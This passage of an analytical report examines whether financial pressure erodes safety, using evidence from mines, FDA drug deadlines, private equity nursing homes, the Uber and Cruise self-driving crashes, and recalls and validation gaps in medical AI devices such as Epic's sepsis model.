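Charles and colleagues explain this by noting that an hour of safety training is an hour without digging, which loses the company more money when copper is expensive. To separate this from the effect of having more cash, they looked at companies that own mines producing different metals. If the price of gold rises, a company with a gold mine and a copper mine has more money for both, but its copper is worth no more than before. In those cases, injuries at the copper mine fell.

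Both pressures exist, and in these mines the cost of lost production was the stronger. In the Goel–Okumoto model, higher demand raises *c3*, the monthly cost of waiting, so even a developer with plenty of cash would release sooner. The mining study is the best evidence that real companies behave this way. It also helps explain why some economists found that injuries rise in economic booms while others found that struggling companies are less safe.

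### Deadlines for new drugs

A company that is running out of money faces a deadline, and deadlines may affect safety even where nobody stands to profit. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new drugs may be sold, has worked to target dates since the 1990s under an arrangement in which drug companies pay fees towards the cost of review. According to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, the FDA promised to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six for priority drugs, and average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

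Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008) studied drugs approved just before FDA review deadlines. Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008) reports that they had approval times for all new types of drug the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004, so they could compare approval times before and after the deadlines were introduced. Once there were deadlines, approvals began to cluster in the last weeks before them. Drugs approved in the final two months before a deadline had about five times the odds of later being withdrawn for safety reasons, though withdrawals were so rare that the true figure could have been anywhere from just over one to more than twenty times. Harvard News Office (2008) reports that drugs approved under deadline pressure were also more likely to need changes to their labels or manufacture.

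The FDA disputed the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* reports that Carpenter admitted errors the agency had pointed out, but said the FDA's own records also contained errors and stood by the conclusion. In the revised figures, 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 had a 15% chance of a severe safety problem later, which amounts to about 13 drugs. Moving three or four of those 13 to another category would noticeably change the result, so the finding depends heavily on accurate approval dates.

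Even perfect records would leave a problem much like the one with bad management, because a drug that raises difficult questions will keep reviewers busy until the last week and is also more likely to cause trouble later, whether or not the deadline rushed anybody. A count of safety problems also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a good drug fourteen months earlier. The bunching of approvals near the deadline is the more secure finding, because it shows that a fixed date changes when people decide to approve a product.

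### New owners

Private equity firms buy companies, usually with a lot of borrowed money, and aim to sell them at a profit within several years. If debt and pressure for quick returns make companies less safe, the ones these firms own should be among the least safe.

Private equity ownership seems to make American nursing homes less safe for some patients. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Gupta, Howell, Yannelis and Gupta, 2024) studied older people whose short stays were paid for by Medicare, the government insurance scheme. Homes tended to have healthier patients after a private equity purchase, which would hide any decline in care. To account for this, the study relied on people's tendency to choose a home near where they live, since whether the nearest home belongs to a private equity firm should have little to do with how ill someone is. On this comparison, private equity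 ownership raised deaths by about 11%. Nurse staffing and compliance with care standards also fell. An earlier version of the paper found that the homes also spent more of their money on interest, rent and fees to the new owners.

The estimate applies only to patients whose choice of home depended on distance, and it doesn't show whether debt, impatience or some other feature of the new owners caused the effect. Huang and Bowblis (2019) used a similar method on long-stay residents in Ohio and found no decline in quality in the short term.

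In other industries, private equity ownership has appeared to improve safety. Bernstein and Sheen (2016) examined health inspections in Florida after buyouts of 101 restaurant chains and found that the restaurants became cleaner and safer. Restaurants that the chains owned improved more than franchised ones with the same name and menu, over which the new owners had less control. Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw found that workplace injuries fell after buyouts, and argued that leaving the stock market had freed managers from short-term pressure. Buyouts also add debt, which another paper by Cohn and Wardlaw found raises injuries, so relief from quarterly forecasts may have mattered more than the added debt.

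Diners can see that a restaurant is dirty and go elsewhere, but patients leaving hospital for a few weeks of care can't easily judge a nursing home, and somebody else pays for it. The same kind of owner may therefore improve quality when customers notice it and reduce it when they don't. This fits Tsoy's model, though nobody has tested it across these industries.

### How much applies to AI developers

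Almost all of these studies measure how well companies look after existing operations. Only the drug study covers the approval of new products, and there the pressure was on the regulator. The comparison with AI is still reasonable, because an airline that delays maintenance and an AI developer that shortens testing are both saving money in ways outsiders can't easily see. But no study in this literature has measured how much earlier a company released a product because it was short of cash.

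A loss also means something different for a young AI developer than for an airline. An airline that loses 50 cents for every dollar of sales is in deep trouble, but a developer with the same losses may be performing as its investors expected, with two years of cash in the bank. Putting its margin into Rose's formula and predicting a disaster would be a mistake. A developer comes closer to an airline's kind of distress when it falls short of its plan, for example when a funding round fails or revenue arrives a year late while payments on a data centre fall due. For a developer with plenty of money and customers waiting, the studies of mines are a better guide than the studies of airlines.

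Most of the effects are modest, with accidents or injuries changing by roughly 5–12%. In these industries, the law sets minimum standards, inspectors visit, and companies pay for at least some of the harm through wages, insurance or lost business. The effects could be larger where those restraints are weaker, though Rose's stronger result for small airlines is only slight evidence of this.

Airlines and mines also have agreed definitions of an accident, and inspectors can check whether they follow the rules. There is no agreed failure rate for a coding agent or a chatbot, so a developer under pressure can lower its own standard before release instead of missing it, and an accident record wouldn't show the change.

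## Crash investigations and funding histories of self-driving car companies

Outsiders can count the failures of self-driving cars more easily than those of any other AI product, because a crash leaves injuries, police reports and sensor logs. After two crashes, investigators also obtained internal records of who made which decisions and why. In the first, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. In the second, in October 2023, a robotaxi from Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary, dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. Uber's self-driving unit was reportedly spending at least $600 million a year and Cruise about $2 billion. Both had little or no revenue, and each depended on a parent company that could stop funding it.

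### Uber in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at about ten at night when a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car hit her at 39 miles per hour. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash from the car's data. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence:

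| Seconds before impact | What the software did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched several times between "vehicle" and "unknown" |
| 2.6 | Reclassified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Reclassified her as unknown, partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
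| 1.2 | Reclassified her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Began a gradual slowdown and sounded an alarm |

Uber's software discarded an object's tracking history each time it reclassified the object, so it treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects, several of which appeared to be standing still. The software also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times and its test drivers had encountered jaywalkers.

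Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for something that wasn't there. The driver was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no warning when it began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within the software's braking limit after the delay, it would only slow gradually, even though braking hard would have softened the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking because the two systems' radars might interfere. Later simulations by Volvo suggested that its system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

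The only remaining safeguard was the driver, who was streaming a video on her phone and had spent about a third of the trip looking down. Uber filmed its drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Until autumn 2017, each car carried two people, one to watch the road and one to log events on a laptop. Uber then gave both jobs to one person. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, including Cruise, used two people.

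Uber's self-driving unit had more than 1,000 employees but no safety division, formal safety plan or dedicated safety manager. The NTSB gave the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of drivers as contributing factors, and attributed them to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's decision to cross there while impaired by drugs and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing, but did not mention money in its statement of cause.

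Uber's decision to use a single driver in each test car did have an economic purpose, however. The company told the NTSB that this allowed it to put more cars on the road, and that a new tablet had made the logging simple enough for one person. This is the clearest documented link between cost and the loss of a safeguard in either case. It shows Uber trying to get more testing from its staff, which a company with plenty of cash might also do.

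The repairs were surprisingly easy. Before testing resumed nine months after the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's braking could stay on, removed the one-second delay, programmed the software to expect jaywalkers and put the second person back in the car. In a simulation of the accident, software from September 2018 braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, although it was then testing at no more than 25 miles per hour.

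Most of the missing protections were ordinary ones that Uber's self-driving unit could afford, and none resembled the expensive last "nine" of reliability. The cost of closing that final gap can't explain why the car wasn't designed to handle jaywalkers, though money could still have contributed to the crash by affecting what managers worked on first.

The crash also only loosely fits the definition of early release. Uber had stopped carrying passengers in November 2017 and was using the cars for tests, and Arizona had set no performance standard for them.

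### The ride for the chief executive

The evidence of pressure inside Uber comes from journalists. In 2018, Business Insider interviewed seven current and former employees of the self-driving unit and read internal emails. It reported that the unit was spending between $600 million and $1 billion a year, and that its leaders feared that Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, would cancel the project. They planned to take him on a demonstration ride around April 2018 and hold a big public demonstration at the end of the year.

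In November 2017, a member of Uber's product team sent out a document that allowed only one "bad experience" per ride for the public demonstration. Engineers can make a ride smoother without improving the software's ability to recognise objects. 4brad's *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* explains that a car can't brake for every possible object it detects, so engineers must choose how certain a detection has to be before the car brakes.

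Suppose the software detects 100 objects and correctly gives each a 5% chance of being a real obstacle. If the car brakes for all of them, it makes 95 unnecessary stops, and if it brakes for none, the ride is smooth but the driver has to deal with five real obstacles. Better recognition would reduce both kinds of error but can take years, while changing the threshold for braking takes almost no time or money. A developer with a reliability gap and a demonstration in five months would be tempted to change the threshold instead.

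Two days after the product document, several engineers announced by email that they were turning off the car's ability to brake hard or swerve in an emergency. They later restored some of the swerving but not the hard braking. The engineers said they had disabled these manoeuvres for safety, because a sudden one could cause an accident if other drivers weren't paying attention. One employee told Business Insider that gentler responses might also give a smoother ride.

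Employees suggested that Uber's engineers switched off the braking to please Khosrowshahi, and the timing fits, but no published document records that motive. Safety could also have been a reason. The NTSB counted 37 crashes and incidents involving Uber's self-driving cars in the 18 months before Tempe, and in 25 of them another vehicle had hit the Uber car from behind. Needless braking could cause crashes like these, though the NTSB doesn't give it as the reason. Braking for false alarms would have been dangerous in traffic and embarrassing in a demonstration, so switching it off served both purposes.

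Uber decided to use one driver per car before the November document, so the "bad experience" target can't have caused that decision. Pressure to accumulate miles is a better explanation. Former employees told Business Insider that bonuses rewarded people for reaching milestones quickly. Uber replied that only a few people had received such bonuses and that it had ended them. It conceded that some of its measures of progress had created "perverse incentives", because counting the miles a car drove without help could discourage drivers from taking over when they should.

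Other reporting supports the account that the unit was in trouble. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking to give their new CEO a glitch-free* summarises a New York Times investigation that also found anxiety about the April ride. The investigation's reporter told Cheddar that Uber's cars could go only about 13 miles between human interventions, while Waymo's went nearly 5,600. Taken literally, these figures put Uber more than two and a half nines behind, although the two companies drove different routes and may have counted interventions differently.

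Days before the crash, a manager named Robbie Miller warned Uber's leaders that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", according to an email quoted in *Uber Reportedly Warned of Self-Driving Car Crashes Before April Fatality* (Sherman, 2018).

Khosrowshahi corresponds to the investor in the earlier models, and the ride to the milestone. The unit wasn't about to run out of cash, but it had to show him progress, and he could judge the smoothness of a ride much more easily than the quality of the unit's testing.

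### Cruise in San Francisco

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which braked but struck her. An engineering firm hired by Cruise concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. But the robotaxi's software then wrongly classified the crash as a side impact and tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. According to notes by Luu on the official investigation, the car's programming allowed it to go up to 100 feet, but it stopped because one wheel was spinning on her leg, which led the software to detect a wheel-sensor fault.

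The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise had dealt with the authorities after a crash, and Cruise (2024) filed the report with a California regulator. By the morning after the crash, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise staff then met city, state and federal officials, planning to play a 45-second video and answer any questions. Nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging at these meetings, and in three of them a poor internet connection probably prevented the officials from seeing the whole video clearly.

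Cruise kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately after the impact, after its communications team knew otherwise. Cruise's first two written reports to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, also did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise had made a paralegal mainly responsible for preparing them. California suspended Cruise's permit to run driverless cars on October 24.

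Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but said the evidence didn't establish that employees meant to mislead them. The firm was working for Cruise and GM and interviewed no regulators, so its finding on intent deserves some caution. Cruise later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine for lying about the dragging, according to a headline in AP's *GM to retreat from robotaxis and stop funding its Cruise autonomous vehicle* (2024).

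The investigation recorded one important safety decision, although it didn't cover the safety of the cars. On the day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to take the fleet off the road until they had a quick fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data didn't justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the accident an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event.

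Cruise's fleet kept running for another three weeks. The company then recalled 950 vehicles and said it had developed an update that would have kept the car still after the impact. As in Uber's case, fixing the specific fault didn't take years.

According to Luu's notes, this was Cruise's first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles of driving, so Vogt's argument had some basis. But a clean record before the accident didn't show that the software could recognise a person trapped under the car. The fleet may rarely have encountered that situation, and after the accident the engineers knew that every car could respond to it dangerously.

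### Cruise's money

Cruise had $1.7 billion in cash on September 30, two days before the crash. Just Auto, citing Reuters, calculates that this was enough for nine months, which implies spending of about $190 million a month. Honda, a major investor, said after the crash that it didn't plan to put in more. Cruise lost $1.9 billion in the first nine months of 2023, about 40% more than in the same months of 2022, according to Fortune (2023). GM could always have added money, so in practice how long Cruise could keep operating depended on how long GM was willing to fund it.

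In 2021, GM told investors that Cruise could bring in $50 billion in revenue, and its chief executive, Mary Barra, later tied that figure to 2030. EVMagz reported that Barra repeated the forecast even after Argo AI, a rival funded by Ford and Volkswagen, had closed. According to EV inFocus, GM's finance chief told an investor conference that Cruise had "not backed off" its target of $1 billion in 2025 and that it was "time to start putting up the numbers". Cruise brought in less than $500 million in total between 2016 and its closure.

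These targets may have made Cruise expand too quickly. Billy Riggs, who studies autonomous vehicles at the University of San Francisco, thought the $50 billion projection probably assumed full-speed expansion. In *Commentary on GMs Pullback from Cruise*, he contrasts this "aggressive scaling strategy" with Waymo's.

Employees, by contrast, blamed a culture that put speed before safety and said Vogt wanted to dominate Waymo as Uber had dominated Lyft, according to The New York Times' *G.M.’s Cruise Moved Fast in the Driverless Race. It Got Ugly* (2023), as quoted on Slashdot. Bloomberg also reported that insiders thought Vogt had pushed to grow too fast. An ambitious founder competing with a rival might have done the same with any investor.

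Press reports after the crash also suggested that Cruise's cars were less reliable than their driverless operation implied. Michigan Public (2023), summarizing other outlets' reporting, said that remote staff had to intervene every 2.5 to 5 miles and that internal documents described difficulty detecting children. An intervention may only be advice about a blocked lane, not a response to a near-accident. But each one takes a paid person's time, so expanding at that level of reliability would have raised Cruise's costs along with its revenue.

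The table shows how closely the records connect money to each major decision.

| Decision | Reason on record | Link to money |
|---|---|---|
| Uber uses one driver per car | More test cars on the road, simpler logging | Documented in Uber's statement to the NTSB |
| Uber turns off hard braking | False alarms and risk to other traffic | Inferred from the planned demonstrations and the timing |
| Uber turns off Volvo's braking | Possible radar interference | None in the NTSB's explanation |
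| Cruise keeps its fleet running | Overall safety record | Inferred from its losses and revenue targets |
| Cruise expands quickly | Rivalry with Waymo, according to insiders | Inferred from GM's forecasts |
| GM stops funding robotaxis | Time and money needed, growing competition | Documented in GM's statement |

GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business in December 2024, 14 months after the crash. GM (2024) cited its spending priorities and the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand the business. Fortune (2025) reports that GM expected to save $1 billion a year. Cruise's operating losses since 2016 had passed $10 billion, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. This was the decision most clearly about money, and GM gave up on the product instead of rushing it onto the road.

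### How other developers paid for the wait

Waymo began inside Google in 2009 and relied solely on its parent's money until it took its first outside investment in 2020. It opened a paid taxi service near Phoenix in December 2018 but kept safety drivers in the cars, and didn't offer driverless rides to the general public there until October 2020. A company that needed fares to survive could hardly have kept a driver in every taxi for so long. Waymo raised $16 billion in a single round in February 2026. As noted earlier, Kelly estimates that it has spent about $25 billion in total.

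Waymo also has the strongest published safety record. By its own analysis, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, November 2026). That reduction is about three-quarters of a nine, and far larger than the 10% improvement at which Kalra and Groves would have allowed cars onto the road. The evidence on deaths is thinner, since RAND's calculation requires 275 million miles without any.

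The same Fortune article reports that on November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt. It then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year. City service continued, at more than half a million rides a week.

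By the end of November, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls, one of which did not yet have a fix, as Carscoops reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026). Waymo had opened freeway rides to the public only a year earlier, so an average over 270 million miles, mostly on city streets, is weak evidence of how safe its cars are on freeways.

Tesla, a listed company, sells driving software that the car's owner must supervise because it isn't yet reliable enough to work alone. In October 2016 the company announced that all its new cars had the hardware for full self-driving. It doesn't publish its total spending on self-driving separately.

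In December 2024, Tesla still planned to start its robotaxi business in 2026, according to Transport Topics' *GM to Wind Down Robotaxi Operations Championed by CEO Barra*. It began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in the front passenger seat. In January 2026, more than nine years after the 2016 announcement, it gave its first public rides there with no employee in the car.

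In November 2025, Tesla's shareholders approved a pay plan for its chief executive, Elon Musk, that includes a milestone of a million robotaxis in commercial operation. Tesla started with a small service that had employees aboard, so the incentive didn't produce a reckless national launch, even though the earlier argument about milestones implies that it should encourage an early launch.

By early 2026, Tesla had reported more than a dozen robotaxi crashes in Austin to NHTSA and had withheld its descriptions of them as confidential. Without the descriptions, outsiders can't tell which crashes the software caused. The count can't be compared directly with human drivers' police-reported crashes, because robotaxi companies must also report minor ones. An employee who could intervene was aboard for most of Tesla's early robotaxi miles, so those miles provide little evidence of how the cars perform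 alone.

Argo AI started in 2016. Ford committed $1 billion to it in 2017, and Volkswagen later agreed to contribute $2.6 billion in cash and assets. In May 2022, Argo began running a few cars without safety drivers in Miami and Austin, but only for its own employees. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo that October. Ford said profitable self-driving at scale would take longer than it had expected, and wrote off $2.7 billion. Argo never opened a driverless service to the public, so it left no safety record comparable with Waymo's.

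Starsky Robotics, a truck company founded in 2015, had far less money, about $20 million. In June 2019 it sent a truck along a public highway in Florida with nobody inside. It closed the following year after a funding round collapsed. Its founder, Stefan Seltz-Axmacher, wrote in *The End of Starsky Robotics* (2020) that for almost two years before the Florida run, the company had done little except safety work, such as documenting the system, testing it until it failed and repairing it. Investors couldn't see this work, and rivals with more impressive features found it easier to raise money.

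Seltz-Axmacher believed the run had about a one-in-a-million chance of a fatal accident, but investors had no good way to check. By the 3/*p* rule, showing this would take about three million runs without a fatal accident. Starsky faced the demonstration problem with investors instead of regulators. A founder whose company failed has a reason to blame its investors, though Seltz-Axmacher also blamed slow progress in AI and the economics of trucking.

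Investors who seem impatient sometimes wait, as they did with Aurora, another truck developer. Aurora started in 2017, took over Uber's self-driving unit after Uber gave up on the business in what Automotive World called a "search for profitability", and went public in 2021. It planned to launch driverless trucks in late 2023 but postponed several times before starting between Dallas and Houston in the spring of 2025. While they waited, shareholders put in another $820 million in July 2023. Aurora lost about $750 million in 2024.

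Weeks after the launch, Aurora put an observer back in the driver's seat at the request of the truck's manufacturer. By October 2025, Aurora reported more than 100,000 driverless miles with no crash caused by its system. That record is encouraging, but it covers far too few miles to measure the risk of a fatal crash.

| Company | Main source of money | Amount | From start to driverless public or commercial service |
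|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Alphabet, then also outside investors | About $25 billion spent (estimate) | 11 years |
| Cruise | GM, Honda and others | Over $10 billion in losses since 2016 | 8 years |
| Tesla | Car and software sales, shareholders | Not published separately | Over 9 years from its 2016 announcement |
| Aurora | Venture capital, then the stock market | About $750 million lost in 2024 | 8 years |
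| Uber | Parent company | $600 million to $1 billion a year | Never |
| Argo AI | Ford and Volkswagen | About $3.6 billion committed | Never |
| Starsky | Venture capital | About $20 million raised | Never |

### Does patient money buy reliability?

Waymo has been funded the longest and has the best safety record, while the two worst accidents happened at companies whose parent companies were losing patience or had promised quick revenue. This is consistent with long-term funding making cars safer, but the comparison covers seven companies that differ in many ways.

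The fairest comparison is between Waymo and Cruise in San Francisco in 2023, when both ran driverless taxis on the same streets under the same regulators, and both had wealthy parent companies. *How GM's Cruise robotaxi bet derailed, turned into industry cautionary tale* (Parker, Guerrero and Melendez, 2025) reports that both companies' cars stalled at junctions and blocked emergency vehicles, but that Waymo expanded cautiously while Cruise tried to spread across the country quickly. Local rules can't explain that difference. Funding might explain it, because GM had told its investors to expect revenue within a few years. The ambition of Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, might also explain it, and the comparison can't separate the two.

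Waymo had also started four years before Cruise. It was only beginning to test cars with nobody behind the wheel in 2017, when it was eight years old. Cruise was already giving driverless rides to the public at that age. Some of that speed was legitimate, because a later developer can hire experienced engineers and buy better sensors and chips. Reaching the road in fewer years therefore doesn't prove that a company skipped anything.

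Technical choices explain less than people often claim in public. Waymo uses lidar, which measures distances with lasers, along with radar and cameras, while Tesla relies on cameras. This difference could greatly affect their eventual reliability. But Uber's car also had lidar, which detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the crash. The car hit her because the software mishandled the detection and because Uber had removed protections that might have compensated for the software's mistakes.

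Weak regulation made it easier for Uber to test as it did, but Waymo was testing in the same part of Arizona under the same rules and had no comparable accident there. Regulators had more influence once they were willing to act. California stopped Cruise's driverless service in 2023 and took Waymo off the freeways three years later, although Waymo was far better funded and had a much stronger safety record.

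Reliability can also attract funding. Waymo raised $16 billion more than five years after opening its driverless service, when investors could see that the cars worked, so that round could not have caused its earlier safety record. Only Alphabet's support during the first eleven years is good evidence that patient funding helped, and even then Alphabet may have kept paying partly because its engineers were making progress.

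Patience seems to have been necessary for Waymo's slow approach, but it plainly wasn't sufficient for success, and a list of only the surviving companies would overstate its effect. Apple worked on a car for about ten years and, according to press estimates, spent more than $10 billion before cancelling it in 2024 without selling one. Few companies could have afforded to wait longer. GM also funded Cruise generously for eight years, but that didn't give Cruise a safety culture.

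The models in the earlier sections mostly let a developer either keep testing or release, but owners in this industry often quit instead. Ford and Volkswagen closed Argo before it had opened a driverless service to the public, Starsky's investors withdrew after a successful unmanned run, and GM stopped funding Cruise when it could have tried another launch. In all three cases, impatient funders ended the project instead of releasing an unready product. The stronger signs of haste appeared at Uber in late 2017 and at Cruise in 2023, while the parent company was still paying and managers had to convince it to continue.

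## Validation studies, recalls and company failures in medical AI

When a driverless car hits somebody, there is usually a police report. Errors by medical software are harder to see, because ill patients often get worse whether or not the software was wrong. Somebody has to run a study to find out how often the software fails, and American rules often don't require the developer to pay for one.

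### Clearance by resemblance

The FDA regulates much diagnostic software as a medical device. The riskiest devices need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence that they are safe and effective. New kinds of device with low or moderate risk go through the lighter De Novo review. Nearly all AI devices avoid both through *510(k) clearance*, which requires the developer to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals* reports that 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices on the FDA's list at the end of 2025 had taken this route.

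A 510(k) application often needs no test on patients. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* (Windecker, Baj and colleagues, 2025) reviews the FDA's public information on 903 AI devices. Developers reported a clinical study for 505 of them, stated that they had done none for 218, and did not say whether they had done one for the other 180. They described only 12 of the 505 studies as randomised.

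The older device may not have had much testing either. About a third of the AI devices cleared through the 510(k) route descend from products without AI, according to *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025). Windecker and colleagues note that a developer can even claim equivalence to a device that its maker has voluntarily recalled.

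The studies that developers do report are usually small. Where Lin and colleagues could find a sample size, the median was 300. By the 3/*p* rule, a study of 300 patients with no errors would show only about 99% reliability, and few diagnostic tools are error-free over that many patients.

Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 devices to a registered trial, and only three of those trials measured outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. This is probably an undercount, because they relied on trial registration numbers in the FDA's summaries. Windecker's team had found 53 prospective or randomised studies among fewer devices. A device without public evidence may still work well, since the company may have tested it privately. A program that sharpens scans also hardly needs a trial with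 deaths as the endpoint.

Abulibdeh and colleagues attribute the missing trials to financial incentives. They argue that investors value a health start-up by whether it has FDA clearance, and that insurers cover cleared devices without asking whether patients do better. A developer may also replace its software before a long trial of it ends. They are describing the milestone problem from the funding models, with clearance as the milestone, but they offer this as an interpretation and didn't measure it. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins, who studies device recalls, gave MedTech Dive a simpler explanation: "it's not required, and so people don't do it."

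If a developer skips the trial, the cost of demonstrating reliability can shift to a hospital that tests the product after buying it. If no hospital tests it, patients bear the risk of errors that nobody has counted.

### Recalls of AI devices

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer, Dai and colleagues (2025) checked the FDA's recall records for all 950 AI devices the agency had listed by late 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 devices (6.3%). Manufacturers attributed 109 of the recalls to wrong diagnoses or measurements. A recalled device may stay in use if its maker can correct it with an update.

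Of the 182 recalls, 43% came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate for 510(k) devices in general. But only about 3.4% of the devices had a recall in their first year, and a few products account for many of the recalls. In an overlapping sample, Lin and colleagues counted 113 recalls of 40 devices, including 27 of a single device.

Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall compared with those from private companies. Public companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls and 99% of the recalled units. Lee and colleagues suggest that investor pressure to launch faster may explain this, and say the idea needs further study.

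Hardware is an obvious alternative explanation. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that makers had recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, but only 2.1% of standalone software. The big scanner companies, such as GE HealthCare and Siemens Healthineers, are publicly traded. Some of the recalls in Lin's list have nothing to do with AI, including one for a probe handle that could crack and another for lubricating grease that left spots on head scans. Lee's analysis adjusted for medical specialty and year of clearance but not for hardware.

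By a rough calculation, hardware could explain some or all of the gap in recall rates between public and private companies. About a quarter of AI devices include equipment. If public companies made all of those, and nothing else affected recalls, their devices would have a recall rate of about 7.1%, against 2.1% for private companies, which is an odds ratio of about 3.6. Even under these extreme assumptions, the result is below the observed odds ratio of 5.9, but it falls within that estimate's range of 2.4 to 14.6.

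Sales could explain the rest. A product in 2,000 hospitals has more chances to fail than one in 20 hospitals, and more people to notice when it does. Large companies also have staff to investigate complaints and file reports. Neither study divided recalls by the number of devices in use, so a start-up that sold very few units of a faulty product would look safe.

Among recalled products, 40% of those from private companies lacked clinical validation, compared with 78% from established public companies and 97% from smaller public ones. This fits the investor explanation, since smaller public companies probably depend most on good news for their share price. But the percentages cover only recalled products, and a few devices recalled repeatedly could account for them. A convincing test would compare the same company before and after it went public, or use an outside shock to companies' cash,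 as Kini and colleagues did for recalls in other industries.

The link between recalls and missing clinical studies is also less certain than it looks from the raw recall rates. In Ren's data, makers had recalled 7.8% of the devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. After adjustment for hardware and other factors, the estimated first-year risk for a typical device was 4.9% without a study and 3.7% with one, and the ranges overlapped heavily. But Ren and colleagues also adjusted for problems that users had reported after release. If poor testing causes those problems and they lead to recalls, the adjustment would hide some of the harm from poor testing.

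### Epic's sepsis alerts

Epic Systems sells the electronic records software that more than half of American hospitals use. In 2018, it released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, every 15 minutes. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic built the model on data from 405,000 patient encounters. Epic kept the model's workings private. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it, although the FDA had not cleared it.

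In 2021, University of Michigan researchers published an independent test of Epic's sepsis model, using 38,455 hospital stays. They measured an *AUC* of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the chance that the model scores a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis higher than one who doesn't, so random guessing gets 0.5. The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all patients. Only about one in eight flagged patients had sepsis, and doctors had already treated most of those promptly. The alerts identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received timely antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

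The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains why Epic's figures were so much better. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to the moment a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team excluded scores recorded after that moment, because an alert about a patient a doctor is already treating is of little use. Karandeep Singh, who led the research, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a definition that didn't matter clinically. Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model as a hospital should before using it.

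Later work supported Singh. In a 2024 study, the sepsis model did barely better than chance when researchers counted only predictions made before doctors had begun to act. University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that the researchers suspect some of the patient data encodes what doctors already think. Such a model can score well in a test by using signs that doctors already suspect sepsis, even though it is meant to warn them.

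Hospitals had several reasons to buy Epic's sepsis model without proof that it worked. The researchers blamed loose regulation and the model's easy integration with Epic's records, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Federal agencies judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, so managers wanted to do something about them. Epic had also paid hospitals up to $1 million to use its algorithms, according to an account of a STAT investigation in the AI Incident Database.

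According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. It uses a more flexible type of model and a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and it is trained on each hospital's own patients. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version in the same health systems.

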